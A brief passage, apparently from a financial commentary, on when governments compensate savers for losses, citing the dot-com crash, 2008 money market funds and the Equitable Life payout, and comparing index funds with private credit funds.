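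Americans lost a great deal in their 401(k) accounts in the dot-com crash, and the US government did not repay them. Governments have been more willing to help when savers believed their money was safe, as with money market funds in 2008, or when officials shared the blame. In 2010, the British government agreed to pay about £1.5 billion to customers of the insurer Equitable Life because regulators had failed to supervise it properly.

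By that standard, savers who lost money on an ordinary index fund would have a weak claim to compensation. Savers who could not withdraw from a private credit fund would have a stronger one, particularly if the government had encouraged employers to offer the fund.
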